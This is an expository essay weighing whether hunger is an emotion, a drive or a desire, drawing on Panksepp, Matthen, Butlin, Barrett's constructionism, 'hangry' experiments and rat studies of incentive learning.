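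Panksepp counted seven emotional systems and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) reviews the main evidence for them, which comes from electrodes placed deep in the brain, below the cortex. Current in the right spot produces a whole emotional reaction, and stimulating the FEAR circuit has similar effects in rats, cats and primates. Animals also treat the current as good or bad, switching it off if it makes them attack in anger and on if it makes them explore.

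According to *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory*, hunger does not pass this test because nobody has mapped hunger or thirst with the kind of stimulation that arouses basic emotional responses. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes 1960s experiments in which electrodes in the hypothalamus made rats eat, drink, mate or look after young. Panksepp notes that these behaviours turned out to be interchangeable, and he concluded that the current was activating SEEKING, a general system for finding what an animal needs. If so, the electrodes produced the search that hunger normally sets off, rather than hunger itself.

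Panksepp's argument is weaker now that experimenters can switch on AgRP neurons. Doing so makes a well-fed mouse eat, and is unpleasant for the mouse when there is no food. This looks much like meeting his test for an emotional system, which is that stimulating a deep brain circuit produces characteristic behaviour and has a valence of its own. He could reply that the circuit still exists to monitor the body's energy, but then his classification depends on the source of the signal, and the stimulation test adds little.

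Panksepp never doubted that hunger is felt. In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (2007), he objects to Denton's view that emotions and bodily drives do not differ in any meaningful way, but both men think that animals consciously suffer from thirst. Panksepp's allies vary in how they use the word "drive". *The Emergence of Psychoanalytic Metaneuropsychology* reports that his long-standing collaborator Solms calls the emotional systems drives too. The article itself classes them as "relational" drives, in contrast to the homeostatic drives for food, sleep and warmth.

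Antonio and Hanna Damasio divide feelings into emotions and homeostatic feelings. According to *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025), a homeostatic feeling, such as hunger, thirst or well-being, arises when the body moves significantly away from balance, for worse or for better. The feeling of an emotion reflects a pattern of several such shifts in response to a challenge or an opportunity. For example, when an animal meets a predator, its heart beats faster and it needs more energy, and these changes contribute to its feeling of fear. According to *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of Antonio Damasio's book of the same name, he thinks emotional feelings evolved later, together with animals' images of their interactions with their surroundings.

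On this account, hunger involves a single bodily change and fear involves a pattern of such changes, so the two are made of the same kind of material. Singer and Damasio propose that homeostatic feelings have a special physical basis. Most of the nerve fibres that carry signals from the internal organs lack myelin, an insulating sheath, so chemicals in the surrounding tissue can act on them along their length. But many signals from a racing heart, as in fear, travel along the same nerves. The lack of myelin therefore does not explain how hunger differs from fear, though it may help explain how bodily feelings differ from vision or reasoning.

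### Matthen's case that hunger is a desire to eat

The Damasios' criterion also fits hunger less well than it seems to, because people often get hungry when their bodies are not significantly out of balance. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023), the philosopher Mohan Matthen notes that people get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell something delicious, and when they expect to eat in company. They also get hungrier if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that their last meal was smaller than usual. Matthen counts all of this as real hunger because it involves the release of ghrelin.

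In the 1960s, Stanley Schachter and his colleagues studied flight crews who had crossed the Atlantic westwards and had not eaten for hours. The thinner crew members wanted a meal when they landed, but the heavier ones did not, because it was mid-afternoon local time. Schachter took findings like this to mean that overweight people have trouble telling hunger from outside cues to eat. Matthen replies that appetite is supposed to respond to outside cues. Digestion is slow, so anyone who ate until her energy stores had recovered would eat for hours and take in far too much. And for people who could not count on their next meal, it made sense to eat rich food whenever they found it. Appetite therefore has to anticipate shortages and surpluses as well as react to them.

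If that is right, hunger does not indicate any single fact. Low energy stores, one o'clock and the smell of bread have little in common except that each makes it a good time to eat. Matthen concludes that hunger is simply a desire to eat, not the perception of a need from which a person then works out that she should eat.

He uses two definitions of desire. The first is that a desire for something is a state that, just by occurring, gives a person a reason to bring that thing about, although other reasons can outweigh it. In animals that cannot reason, the state motivates action just by occurring. The second, adapted from the philosopher Tim Schroeder, is that a desire makes it rewarding to act in ways that lead to its object, so the person learns to repeat those actions when she is in that state again. If the courier is hungry in an unfamiliar town and comes across a good noodle bar down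 an alley, she is more likely to try that alley the next time she is hungry there.

Matthen compares three versions of the same day to show that hunger fits the first definition. In each, it is one o'clock and the courier has had nothing but coffee since seven. In the first version, she notices that she is hungry and eats. In the second, she is so busy looking for an address that she doesn't notice her hunger, and it has no effect. In the third, she notices it but puts lunch off because she has an urgent parcel to deliver. Matthen argues that hunger is therefore something she takes into account when deciding what to do, unlike a habit or an addiction, which can influence a person's actions even when she isn't paying attention to it. This is less convincing for severe hunger, which is hard to ignore and very hard to overrule, but Matthen makes the claim only for normal cases.

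Hunger can also motivate eating without any other desire. Matthen's dog eats what is in his bowl without knowing that food restores his energy, is good for him or will make him less hungry. This counts against the common idea that people eat to get rid of an unpleasant feeling. Matthen imagines someone with an eating disorder who knows that no amount of food will make her stop feeling hungry. She would still have a reason to eat, and there seem to be no grounds for denying that hunger motivates her.

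Matthen also argues that hunger is not a sensation in the stomach. People feel cramps in their stomachs, but he regards hunger as a state of the whole person. He points out that ordinary mealtime hunger usually comes without pangs, and that a quick sandwich can remove the desire to eat without making anyone feel full. Pangs and bloating come only with extreme hunger or fullness. He thinks people recognise a pain as a hunger pang partly because they already know they want to eat.

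So someone can need food without being hungry. Some diabetes and antipsychotic drugs cause the release of ghrelin, and Matthen says that patients who take them really are hungry, however much energy they have stored. But he says a bored person who fancies a biscuit is not hungry, even if she thinks she is, because her desire does not have the hormonal cause that hunger has. This is hard to reconcile with his view that feeling hungry and being hungry are the same thing. If a desire to eat must have a particular hormonal cause to count as hunger, then the way it feels is not enough.

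Matthen agrees that emotions, like hunger, belong to the whole person and not to some part of her, but he distinguishes the two by what they lead to. An emotion involves an evaluation of a situation, or a general tendency to act, and leaves the choice of action fairly open. Someone who is sad has suffered a loss, and she may respond by mourning, keeping to herself or burying herself in work. Hunger motivates one kind of act, eating, without any judgement that the situation makes eating a good idea. A theory that hunger is an emotion would also have to explain how the evaluation leads to eating, and Matthen thinks no such step exists.

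He calls hunger an *underived* desire, which means the hungry person has not reasoned her way to it from a more general desire. Eating is a final goal for her. He also thinks that animals that move about need desires like this. A sponge can feed without moving and never has to choose between eating and hiding. A mouse cannot forage, sleep and hide at the same time, so it needs states that compete to control what it does next and that help it learn where the food is.

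### Schroeder, Butlin and Klein

Schroeder also keeps hunger apart from emotion, but he treats it as a derived desire. It comes from a standing desire, one that is always present, to keep the body's energy in balance. He attributes this standing desire to the hypothalamus and not to the person. When energy runs low, the standing desire produces a temporary desire to eat, much as a standing desire to stay dry produces a desire for an umbrella when it rains.

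Matthen's main objection is that Schroeder's theory gets the timing of reward wrong. On that theory, only satisfying underived desires is rewarding, so the reward for eating would have to come from the body's return to balance. But digestion takes time, and rats and people find sweet food rewarding as soon as they taste it. Matthen also objects that hunger moves the whole animal to act, so it makes little sense to trace it to a desire that belongs to the hypothalamus.

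The timing suggests that eating is rewarding in itself, but the nutrients could provide a second reward. In mice, the dopamine response to a new food grows once the food is familiar, so at least part of a food's attraction comes from experience with it, which could include what happens after the meal.

The disagreement with Patrick Butlin is more fundamental. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), Butlin sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, because they influence action in different ways. As Matthen summarises his view, hunger works indirectly by changing what an animal finds rewarding. Butlin relies on experiments in which hunger changed how hard animals worked for a food only after they had learned what that food was worth to them when hungry. On this view, hunger would make a sandwich more rewarding for the courier to eat. She knows this from having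 eaten sandwiches when hungry before, so she forms a desire for one. That desire gets her to the shop, and hunger is only part of its cause.

Matthen replies to Butlin and Schroeder in a footnote, saying that they mean something different by a derived desire than he does. For him a desire is derived only if the person reaches it by reasoning, while for them it is enough that some general disposition responds to present conditions. This is a fair reply to Schroeder, but it hardly addresses Butlin, who argues from animal behaviour that hunger is not a desire of any sort.

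Part of the dispute is still about words. Under Matthen's second definition, an underived desire makes actions rewarding if they lead to its object. Butlin thinks hunger has a similar effect, so they could agree about what is happening in a hungry mouse while Matthen calls its state a desire and Butlin calls it a drive. Their substantive disagreement is over Matthen's first definition. Matthen is right if hunger alone gives an animal a motive to do whatever will get it food. But if the animal must first learn what a food is worth when it is hungry, hunger does not meet this definition for any food the animal has not yet tried while hungry.

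Whether hunger is a desire also affects how it compares with wanting money. In Matthen's scheme, the courier's hunger and her wish for wages are both desires, but she came to want wages by reasoning that she needs them to pay the rent. That makes hunger more like wanting money than like fear. In Butlin's scheme, the wish for wages is a desire and hunger is something else. This fits better with the fact that her hunger returns however often she satisfies it and whatever she believes about its usefulness.

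Colin Klein proposes that hunger is a command from the body. He developed the idea mainly for pain, and it explains why both states are so insistent and why neither goes away when a person decides to ignore it. But a command gives someone a reason to act only if she accepts the authority of whoever gives it. The courier has a reason to turn left if a police officer orders her to, but not if a stranger does. Klein therefore adds that people accept their bodies as an authority. Matthen replies that hunger does not require this, since a hungry dog does not have to recognise any authority before it eats.

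Klein also doubts that hunger can be a person's own desire, because it arrives unbidden, as sensations do, and doesn't come from her judgement. Matthen accepts that nobody decides to be hungry but thinks that this doesn't matter. People don't choose what they see either, yet they reason from it, and they can reason from "I am hungry" to a decision to eat in the same way.

Viktoriia Kononova (2025), in *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives*, raises a different objection to the view that hunger is a command. Kononova groups hunger with thirst, pain, itch, nausea, breathlessness and tiredness, which all involve a bodily sensation, are pleasant or unpleasant, and motivate behaviour that helps keep the body in balance. If these states were only commands, the sensation would be hard to explain, because an order to drink does not account for the dryness of a thirsty person's mouth. Treating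 them only as reports on the state of the body makes the motivation hard to explain, since a person can know that she is low on water and not care. Kononova argues that even a simple combination of report and command inherits these problems, and recommends a theory with more than one layer.

This conflicts with Matthen's claim that hunger includes no sensation. His best evidence is mild mealtime hunger, which seems to be only an inclination to eat. Kononova could answer that the sensation is there but faint. Introspection is not a very reliable way to settle this, and people who look for a faint sensation in their stomachs may well find one.

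### Pleasant hunger and panic

Hunger can be enjoyable. Matthen, who credits this observation to the philosophers Ombrato and Phillips, gives the example of someone looking forward to a holiday feast. Larry Herzberg (2019), in *On Sexual Lust as an Emotion*, agrees that mild hunger seems pleasant just before a meal, though he thinks intense hunger may always be unpleasant. These cases fit poorly with a definition of hunger as an unpleasant signal that the body is short of something.

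In Ombrato and Phillips's explanation, hunger itself is still unpleasant. They think that a hungry person feels an aversion to her state of need, but that hunger also makes her more prone to interest in food, excitement about it and pleasure at the thought of eating. Both the aversion and these reactions motivate her to eat. If someone cancels the feast, her excitement turns into disappointment and the aversion remains. Being hungry in everyday life therefore often means having a drive and some emotions at the same time, and people who ask whether "hunger" is an emotion may be thinking of the drive and the emotions together.

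The brain-stimulation experiments fit this explanation. Older drive theories treated drives as unpleasant states that animals act to reduce, so a rat should have avoided any current that gave it an urge to eat. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts that rats instead worked to switch on the same electrodes that made them eat, which helped turn researchers away from those theories. Yet mice dislike having their AgRP neurons switched on when no food is available. The two results are compatible if the electrodes mainly produced the pull toward food and AgRP neurons produce the unpleasant push as well.

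Panic is a problem for Matthen's claim that emotions leave open how a person responds. Someone who smells smoke in a crowded cinema may run for the nearest door without considering anything else. A hungry person, by contrast, can choose what to eat, where to get it and whether to wait. If a narrow range of responses made something a drive, panic would be more of a drive than hunger.

Matthen says only that emotions leave the response open to a much greater extent than bodily urges do. The difference is better described as one of aim. Fear aims at a result, safety, which a person can reach by running or, if the door is locked, by breaking a window or hiding. Hunger aims at the act of eating. A hungry person can get food in many ways, but she has to eat it. On this account panic still differs from hunger, but not every emotion does. Disgust at a rotten mouthful leads straight to spitting it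 out, and most lists of emotions include disgust. Panksepp avoided this problem by classing disgust as a sensory affect.

Matthen's other criterion works better for panic. The person in the cinema runs because she takes the smoke to mean danger, and she will probably calm down if she learns that it comes from a smoke machine on the stage.

### Lust and pain

Panksepp counts lust as one of seven emotional systems, while Bhatia and Loewenstein treat sexual arousal as a drive state, like hunger. They say that drive states are unique among affective states in producing behaviour with specific benefits for the body, as eating raises blood sugar. But sexual arousal fits this description poorly, because going without sex doesn't leave the body short of something it needs, as going without food does. If benefits to reproduction also count, fear and jealousy fit the description too.

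Herzberg argues that lust may be partly an appetite and partly an emotion. Like hunger, it can exist without an object. A person may be hungry for nothing in particular until she sees a menu, and may feel lust for nobody in particular until someone attractive comes along. Once lust has an object, however, its structure is much like that of fear. A bodily feeling combines with a perception or thought of another person, and the person feeling lust can recognise what is happening and reflect on what it means for the two of them. Herzberg also thinks that lust, unlike the other appetites, may have all eleven features that the psychologist Paul Ekman uses to identify basic emotions.

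But hunger can acquire an object too. Smelling fresh bread can make someone hungry for that bread, and Herzberg admits that his way of separating emotions from other motives seems to count some cases of hunger and thirst as emotions. He relies on Ekman's other requirements to exclude them. His case is also helped by the fact that a hungry person will usually accept a different, equally good loaf, while someone who is attracted to one person may not be interested in a substitute. Sexual attraction is not always so particular, though, so this difference supports grouping only some cases of lust with the emotions.

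Pain is hard to classify for the opposite reason. It has much in common with hunger, and Damasio counts both among the primordial feelings, which reflect the condition of the body. But pain has a location, such as the courier's knee, and in Matthen's scheme that makes it a sensation, which hunger is not. Pain also seems to have separable parts. Patients with pain asymbolia can feel where a pain is but do not mind it. Researchers have also described a patient who found a painful stimulus unpleasant but could not say where it was or what it was like.

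So pain may be a sensation together with an aversion to it, and Matthen allows that itches and pains could work in roughly this way. Pain also varies in how much choice it leaves about how to respond. A burnt finger makes a person pull her hand back at once, while someone with a bad back may rest, stretch, take a pill or see a doctor. If leaving a choice of responses were enough to make a state an emotion, back pain would be closer to an emotion than the pain of a burn, which is implausible.

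### Where the line holds

Typical hunger depends more on the state of the body than typical fear does, but this is only a difference of degree. Bhatia and Loewenstein point out that most drive states respond to both internal and external cues. Thirst depends heavily on the amount of fluid and salt in the body, fear depends on threats outside it, and drug cravings depend on both. Hunger is closer to thirst, but the smell of a bakery can also trigger it.

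We also can't separate drives from emotions by saying that drives deal with present needs and emotions with future ones. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* suggests that emotions evolved as extensions of bodily drives that predict threats to the body. Fear, for instance, gets an animal away from a predator before it is injured. But Matthen's examples show that hunger is partly predictive too.

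A clearer difference is that a typical emotion, unlike hunger, can be mistaken. If the courier is afraid of a lorry that turns out to be parked with nobody in it, her fear was misplaced, because she wrongly took herself to be in danger. If she is hungry an hour after a large lunch, her hunger may be a nuisance or a side effect of a drug, but it is not a mistake. Even if she is hungry because she misremembers lunch as a small one, only her memory is wrong. When Matthen says that people with eating disorders feel hungry or full at the wrong times, he means only that their appetite is serving them badly, as a heart does when it beats irregularly.

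Everyday language draws this line in a slightly different place. Anxiety that is not about anything cannot be mistaken in this way, and Herzberg notes that a person can stay angry after she stops believing whatever made her angry. An electrode can make a rat afraid without the rat noticing any danger. Panksepp thought that even natural fear begins with very few objects. A young rat reacts to pain, sudden noises and the smell of cats, and comes to fear the sight of a cat only after a cat has threatened it. Hunger develops similarly, since a baby sucks by instinct and has to learn what else is food. Fear and hunger are therefore most alike in their simplest forms. They become less alike as an animal learns to recognise dangers, because it can then be wrong about whether it is in danger.

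## The view that hunger becomes an emotion when a person interprets it as one

Psychologists called constructionists think the brain constructs each feeling from bodily signals, learned concepts, and the situation. On this view, a bodily state becomes hunger or an emotion only when the brain interprets it. If a courier skips lunch and feels hollow and restless, that state might be hunger outside a sandwich shop and anger ten minutes later, when her dispatcher complains that she is late.

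### One ache, several feelings

The best-known constructionist is the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. In *This is how your brain constructs emotions*, an excerpt from her 2017 book, she writes that a person may experience an ache in the stomach as hunger at the dinner table, or as nausea in flu season. A judge may experience the same ache as a gut feeling that the defendant can't be trusted, and a patient waiting for test results may experience it as anxiety.

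Barrett argues that the brain constantly uses past experience to guess what its sensory signals mean. At her daughter's twelfth birthday party, guests had to identify mashed baby food that she had smeared on nappies. Several gagged even though they knew it was food, because their brains supplied the smell they expected. She thinks the brain interprets signals from inside the body in the same way.

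In Barrett's account, the brain can make an ache in the stomach into hunger or into an emotion, depending on which concept it uses. She says that it uses an emotion concept when it makes the ache into anxiety, disgust or longing, but she doesn't say this of hunger or nausea. So in her terms, hunger doesn't strictly turn into an emotion.

In the version of the theory that Barrett published in 2006, the brain starts from affect, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant and how calm or agitated a person feels, and turns it into an emotion by applying a concept that suits the situation. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, now think that pleasantness and agitation are features the brain works out while it interprets the signals, rather than beforehand. The main experiments on hunger test something closer to the older version.

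### Ambiguous pictures and a faked computer crash

In *Feeling hangry?*, MacCormack and Lindquist (2017) tried to explain why people get "hangry", or bad-tempered from hunger. They proposed that hunger causes unpleasant, agitated feelings, which people take for an emotion if something nearby seems to explain them. Earlier researchers had found similar effects with other causes. For example, Schwarz and Clore (1983) found that bad weather made people less satisfied with their lives, but only if they hadn't realised that the weather was affecting their mood.

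For their first study, MacCormack and Lindquist recruited 250 American adults online and analysed the answers of 218. In each of 40 trials, participants saw an unpleasant or neutral photograph for 75 milliseconds, then a patch of grey noise, then a Chinese character for 100 milliseconds. They had to ignore the photograph and rate the character from 1 (extremely pleasant) to 7 (extremely unpleasant). None of the 218 knew Chinese, so any feeling they had about a character probably came from something other than the character itself. At the end, they rated on a six-point scale how hungry they had been.

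Hunger alone made no difference to the ratings. But people rated characters as more unpleasant after an unpleasant photograph, and this effect grew by 0.06 points with each extra point of hunger. That increase is tiny, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale between the least and the most hungry participants. In standardised terms, the photographs had an effect of 0.26 and hunger changed it by 0.06. Another weakness is that the ratings after unpleasant photographs, taken by themselves, did not reliably rise with hunger.

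The second study, with 140 participants, gave clearer results. It added pleasant photographs that were about as exciting as the unpleasant ones. Ratings after unpleasant photographs were 0.11 points higher for each additional point of hunger, but hunger had no reliable effect after pleasant or neutral ones. So hunger doesn't seem to intensify people's reactions to everything exciting. But MacCormack and Lindquist didn't make anyone hungry in either study, and most participants were not very hungry. People who give extreme answers about hunger may also give extreme answers about unpleasant pictures.

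The third study did vary hunger. MacCormack and Lindquist told 236 psychology students that the study was about vision and had to control for blood sugar. They randomly assigned the students either to fast for at least five hours or to eat within an hour of arriving. Each student then looked at a photograph of a man called Jon, who looked angry, sad or neutral, and wrote about how Jon felt, why, and what he might do. This was meant to get some students thinking about emotions and the rest about something else.

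The students then did a tedious task, judging whether the number of circles on a screen was odd or even. After 100 trials the computer appeared to crash. The experimenter came in looking upset, asked the student which keys she had pressed, and said that she would have to do the whole task again to get her course credit. After two minutes alone, the student filled in a questionnaire about her emotions during the visit, supposedly for a routine check of the department's research quality.

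Of the 119 students in the fasting group, 54 said on arrival that they were not hungry, and 7 of the students who had just eaten said that they were. MacCormack and Lindquist left these 61 people out of the main analysis but also report the results for the full sample. The table gives the average strength of nine unpleasant emotions, including anger, fear, shame and stress, on a scale from 0 to 4.

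| The student wrote about | Fasted and hungry | Ate and not hungry | Everyone who fasted | Everyone who ate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An angry man | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| A sad man | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| A man with a neutral face | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

In both analyses, the fasting students who had not been writing about emotions scored highest, but they still averaged less than 1 out of 4. In the main analysis, the combination of hunger and writing topic accounted for about 6 percent of the variation between students, and hunger alone for about 2 percent. The full sample provides better evidence of cause and effect, because dropping people who didn't get hungry undoes some of the random assignment. The effect was smaller in the full sample but still statistically significant (p = 0.042).

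Despite the study's title, hunger had no reliable effect on anger. It did affect hate, which averaged 0.65 among the hungry students who wrote about a neutral face and no more than 0.25 in any other group. These students also found the experimenter more judgmental, but this result disappeared in the full sample. In the full sample, hunger also affected stress. MacCormack and Lindquist had expected several unpleasant emotions rather than anger in particular, because they think hunger contributes a general unpleasantness that the situation then shapes.

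A common rival explanation is that hungry people lack the energy to control themselves. MacCormack and Lindquist tested this before the crash by timing how long the students kept at a dull, endless puzzle. The hungry students lasted 8.2 minutes and the others 8.9, which is not a reliable difference. However, persistence at a puzzle is only one kind of self-control.

It is less clear why writing about emotions protected people. Elizabeth Davis, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, suggested in NPR's *How hunger pangs make nice people hangry* (2018) that hunger makes people slightly unhappy, sometimes without their noticing, so they direct the feeling at whatever has just annoyed them. MacCormack and Lindquist think that having words such as "anger" in mind helped the students recognise and control what they were feeling. But the students had written about Jon's feelings, not their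 own. All of them had also rated their own hunger when they arrived, so those who got upset must have known they were hungry, but they may not have connected it with their mood.

### Hunger and mood in daily life

Outside the laboratory, people tend to be more irritable when they are hungrier. In *Hangry in the field*, Swami, Hochstöger and colleagues (2022) had 64 adults, most of them Austrian, rate their hunger and mood from 0 to 100 on their phones five times a day for 21 days, producing 9,142 responses. When a person's hunger was 50 points above their own average, their irritability was about 8 points higher and their anger about 5 points higher.

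Everything Swami and colleagues measured, including hunger, sex, age and usual temper, explained 19 percent of the variation in irritability. They write that hunger alone explained 56 percent, but that figure is too high because it includes lasting differences in how irritable people are. They also found no reliable link between hunger and agitation, which doesn't fit MacCormack and Lindquist's assumption that hunger makes people agitated as well as uncomfortable.

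In a larger diary study, *Associations between Hunger and Psychological Outcomes*, de Rivaz, Swendsen and colleagues (2022) followed 748 Swiss adults, aged 60 on average, for seven days. Hunger did not predict anger, sadness or anxiety four hours later, and it predicted feeling slightly more lively and active. These results conflict with the Austrian ones less than they seem to, because people could have eaten and felt better within four hours, whereas Swami and colleagues asked about hunger and mood at the same moment. Swami and colleagues therefore can't tell whether hunger made people irritable or something else, such as a long morning at work, caused both.

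Both studies relied on people's own ratings of hunger. Kaduk, Kaeber and colleagues (2025), in *Glucose levels are associated with mood*, also measured blood sugar, using sensors that 90 healthy adults wore on their upper arms for four weeks. The participants rated their hunger, fullness, happiness and sadness up to twice a day, giving 4,299 sets of ratings. Their mood was slightly better when their glucose was higher, by about 1.1 points on a 200-point scale for a typical rise in glucose.

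Hunger accounted for most of that small association between glucose and mood. Once the team took into account how hungry people said they were, glucose no longer reliably predicted mood, while hunger still did. Kaduk and colleagues conclude that low glucose affects mood through consciously felt hunger, and write that it did so only if participants also reported being hungry.

The data don't fully support the claim that glucose affects mood only in people who feel hungry. If it did, the link between glucose and mood should have been stronger at hungry moments, and the team found no reliable sign of this. They estimated the effect that doesn't go through felt hunger at 0.33 points, with a plausible range of −0.75 to 1.43, so it might be zero or larger than the effect that does (0.78). They also hadn't planned these analyses in advance. And a meal raises glucose, removes hunger and is often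 the nicest part of the day, so glucose, hunger and mood could change together without low glucose causing a bad mood.

Kaduk and colleagues find that hunger affects mood when people notice it, while MacCormack and Lindquist find that it does so when people's attention is elsewhere. These findings seem to conflict, but people can notice that they are hungry without noticing that hunger is affecting their mood. A courier, for example, can know she is hungry and still not realise that this is why her dispatcher seems so unreasonable.

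That may also be why planned fasts have little effect on people's moods. In *Stable cognitive performance while adapting to intermittent fasting*, a randomised trial, people who skipped their morning food rated their bad mood at 17 out of 100 on average, against 15 for those who ate as usual, which was not a substantial difference. People who have agreed to fast know why they feel hungry, and the trial did not involve a faked computer crash. *Trajectory of Psychological Adaptation During an 8-Day Fast* describes the research on fasting as mixed, with some studies finding better moods, some more stress and some no change.

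### Why feeding an emotion is different from being one

The evidence makes it fairly likely that hunger can contribute to an emotion, though probably not by much in people who eat regularly. That doesn't make hunger an emotion, since lack of sleep and hot rooms also make people irritable. One commenter on John Wentworth's essay *Generalized Hangriness* (2025) points out that a headache makes every experience less pleasant but is not an emotion.

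Constructionists have a better argument than this, based on what hunger and emotions are made of. According to The Conversation's *Have you ever been grumpy, only to realize that you're hungry?*, psychologists have traditionally treated hunger as a basic drive with a different basis in the body and brain from emotions. MacCormack and Lindquist think separate systems could explain how hunger sets off anger, but not why people also mistake anxiety for hunger and eat. If hunger, anger and anxiety are all interpretations of the same general unpleasantness, people should mistake these emotions for hunger as well as hunger for these emotions.

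This is suggestive, but separate systems could produce the same confusion. Anxiety and hunger can both upset the stomach, so people might confuse them, much as they mistake heartburn for a heart attack even though the two are different conditions. The experiments also fit the theory that hunger makes a separate anger system easier to trigger. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to give hungry people the same annoyance but different concepts for it, and see whether their emotions differed in kind as well as in strength. The experiment in which students wrote about anger or sadness came closest to this, but those students didn't become especially angry or sad. They ended up about as calm as the students who had eaten.

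### Circuits that work before any concept

A more basic objection is that evolution determines what state an animal is in before the animal applies any concept to it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes basic emotion theory, which holds that anger, fear, disgust and a few other emotions are adaptations that people share with other animals. The case that hunger is such an adaptation is at least as strong, since babies get hungry without being taught. Switching on a mouse's AgRP neurons also makes it want food in particular, which would be hard to explain if the neurons produced only a vague unpleasantness that the mouse then had to interpret.

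Barrett accepts that such circuits exist. In *Emotions Are Real* (2012), she argues that a circuit for freezing or fighting becomes part of an emotion only when people use shared concepts to give it a meaning that it doesn't have physically. Similarly, a banknote is a piece of paper that can buy lunch only because people agree that it can.

This reply works better for anger than for hunger. To be angry with her dispatcher, the courier has to think he treated her badly, and cultures differ on what counts as bad treatment. Her hunger moves her towards food whether or not anyone shares a concept of it. Barrett could say that without the concept, the courier would have the urge to eat but not the experience of hunger. That may be true, but then the theory is about conscious experience. Someone who thinks hunger is a drive can accept it, because the drive was there before the interpretation.

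Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, also objects that Barrett puts too much weight on signals from inside the body. He thinks emotions are states produced by rewards and punishers, which give an animal its goals. On his account, the dispatcher's complaint would make the courier angry because it is unpleasant to receive, even if her stomach didn't ache. The hangry experiments don't refute this, because in the picture studies hunger made a difference only after an unpleasant photograph, and in the third study every student went through the faked crash.

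### When hunger feels like anger at a colleague

People often look back on a bad-tempered hour before lunch and decide that they were wrong to be angry when they were only hungry. It is hard to see how they could be wrong if interpreting a state as anger is what makes it anger. In *Generalized Hangriness*, Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes this experience as a model for emotions in general. A hangry person feels that the people around her are being stupid or inconsiderate, but after she eats, what they did no longer seems so bad.

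Wentworth concludes that an emotion involves a claim about the world that can be true or false. If he is angry that a friend keeps texting him while he works, his anger amounts to the claim that the friend is being inconsiderate. That claim is probably false if he never said he was busy, but probably true if he has asked the friend several times to stop. Excitement about a show involves the claim that the show will be fun.

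He doesn't recommend ignoring an emotion whose claim is false, because it still has a cause that may be worth knowing. He describes raging at badly documented software after three hours of work. The software may well be bad, but most software is, and it doesn't usually upset him this much. He can learn from his anger that he is tired and needs a break. Similarly, the courier's anger at her dispatcher may mostly be a sign that she hasn't eaten for a while.

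MacCormack and Lindquist are less willing to call this a mistake. They argue that a threatening person may really matter more to someone whose body is short of fuel, so a stronger reaction could make sense. That could justify extra caution around a stranger in the street. But the courier is angry about the dispatcher's rudeness, and being short of fuel doesn't make him any ruder.

The courier's anger can be mistaken in a way that the hunger behind it can't. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains this kind of difference by what has to change when a state and the world don't match. An emotion should change to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied by changing the world to match it. Hunger is like a desire in this respect, because the courier can satisfy it by eating.

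Wentworth suggests testing anger that may come from hunger by eating something and seeing whether the anger lasts, which takes about 20 minutes. Some of his readers pointed out that anger that fades after a meal may still have been justified. One of them, Elizabeth, thinks that the things people get hangry about are out of proportion but not random, and that people who usually suppress their anger may find out what really bothers them. This agrees with the picture experiments, where hunger strengthened the effect of unpleasant photographs but not of neutral ones. Another reader, Benquo, adds that some people let problems go once they have eaten, even when they shouldn't. For example, if the dispatcher has been underpaying the courier for months, the courier may calm down after a sandwich and still have a valid complaint.

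## Animal experiments on how hunger changes what is wanted

Suppose the courier has skipped lunch and is riding to a sandwich shop. Her hunger may motivate her directly, or it may only make sandwiches taste better, and she goes because she remembers how good one was the last time she was hungry. The first account fits Matthen's view that hunger is a desire to eat, and the second fits Butlin's view that it is a drive. She can't tell which is true of her because she has eaten hundreds of sandwiches while hungry. Experimenters can find out more easily with rats, because they control what a rat has eaten and how hungry it was at the time.

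By the 1940s, psychologists had two theories of how hunger changes what animals want. On Clark Hull's theory, hungrier animals simply work harder for food. Edward Tolman thought an animal must first eat a food while hungry to learn what it is worth in that state.

### Rats that don't know what hunger does to food

*Animal emotion*, a 2018 review, describes experiments from 1992 in which Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before, either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate drink. He then made some of them hungry and gave them all the lever again, but it no longer delivered food, so the hungry rats couldn't learn during the test how good the food tasted when they were hungry. They pressed no more than the well-fed rats. Rats in another group, which had already eaten the food while hungry, did adjust their pressing to their hunger.

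Balleine found the same effect when rats went from hungry to full. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then let half of them eat their fill. The full rats kept pressing as fast as the hungry ones, unless they had eaten the pellets on a full stomach before training.

Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had found a similar effect in the late 1980s by switching rats from hunger to thirst. While hungry, the rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. Once thirsty, they worked harder for the sugar water only if they had previously had both rewards while thirsty, even though sugar water should have been the better choice for any thirsty rat. Dickinson and Dawson called this process *incentive learning*, in which an animal learns what a reward is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

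Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) report a version with thirst alone in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*. For six days, 32 rats alternated between going without water for 22.5 hours and drinking freely. Half tasted a flavoured solution on their thirsty days and half on the other days. All then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. Before the test, half of each group drank as much water as they liked. The table shows their lever presses as a percentage of the number in the last training session, first when pressing produced nothing and then when it produced the solution again.

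| When the rats first tasted the solution | State in the test | Presses without reward | Presses with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |
| While not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| While thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| While not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% | 71% |

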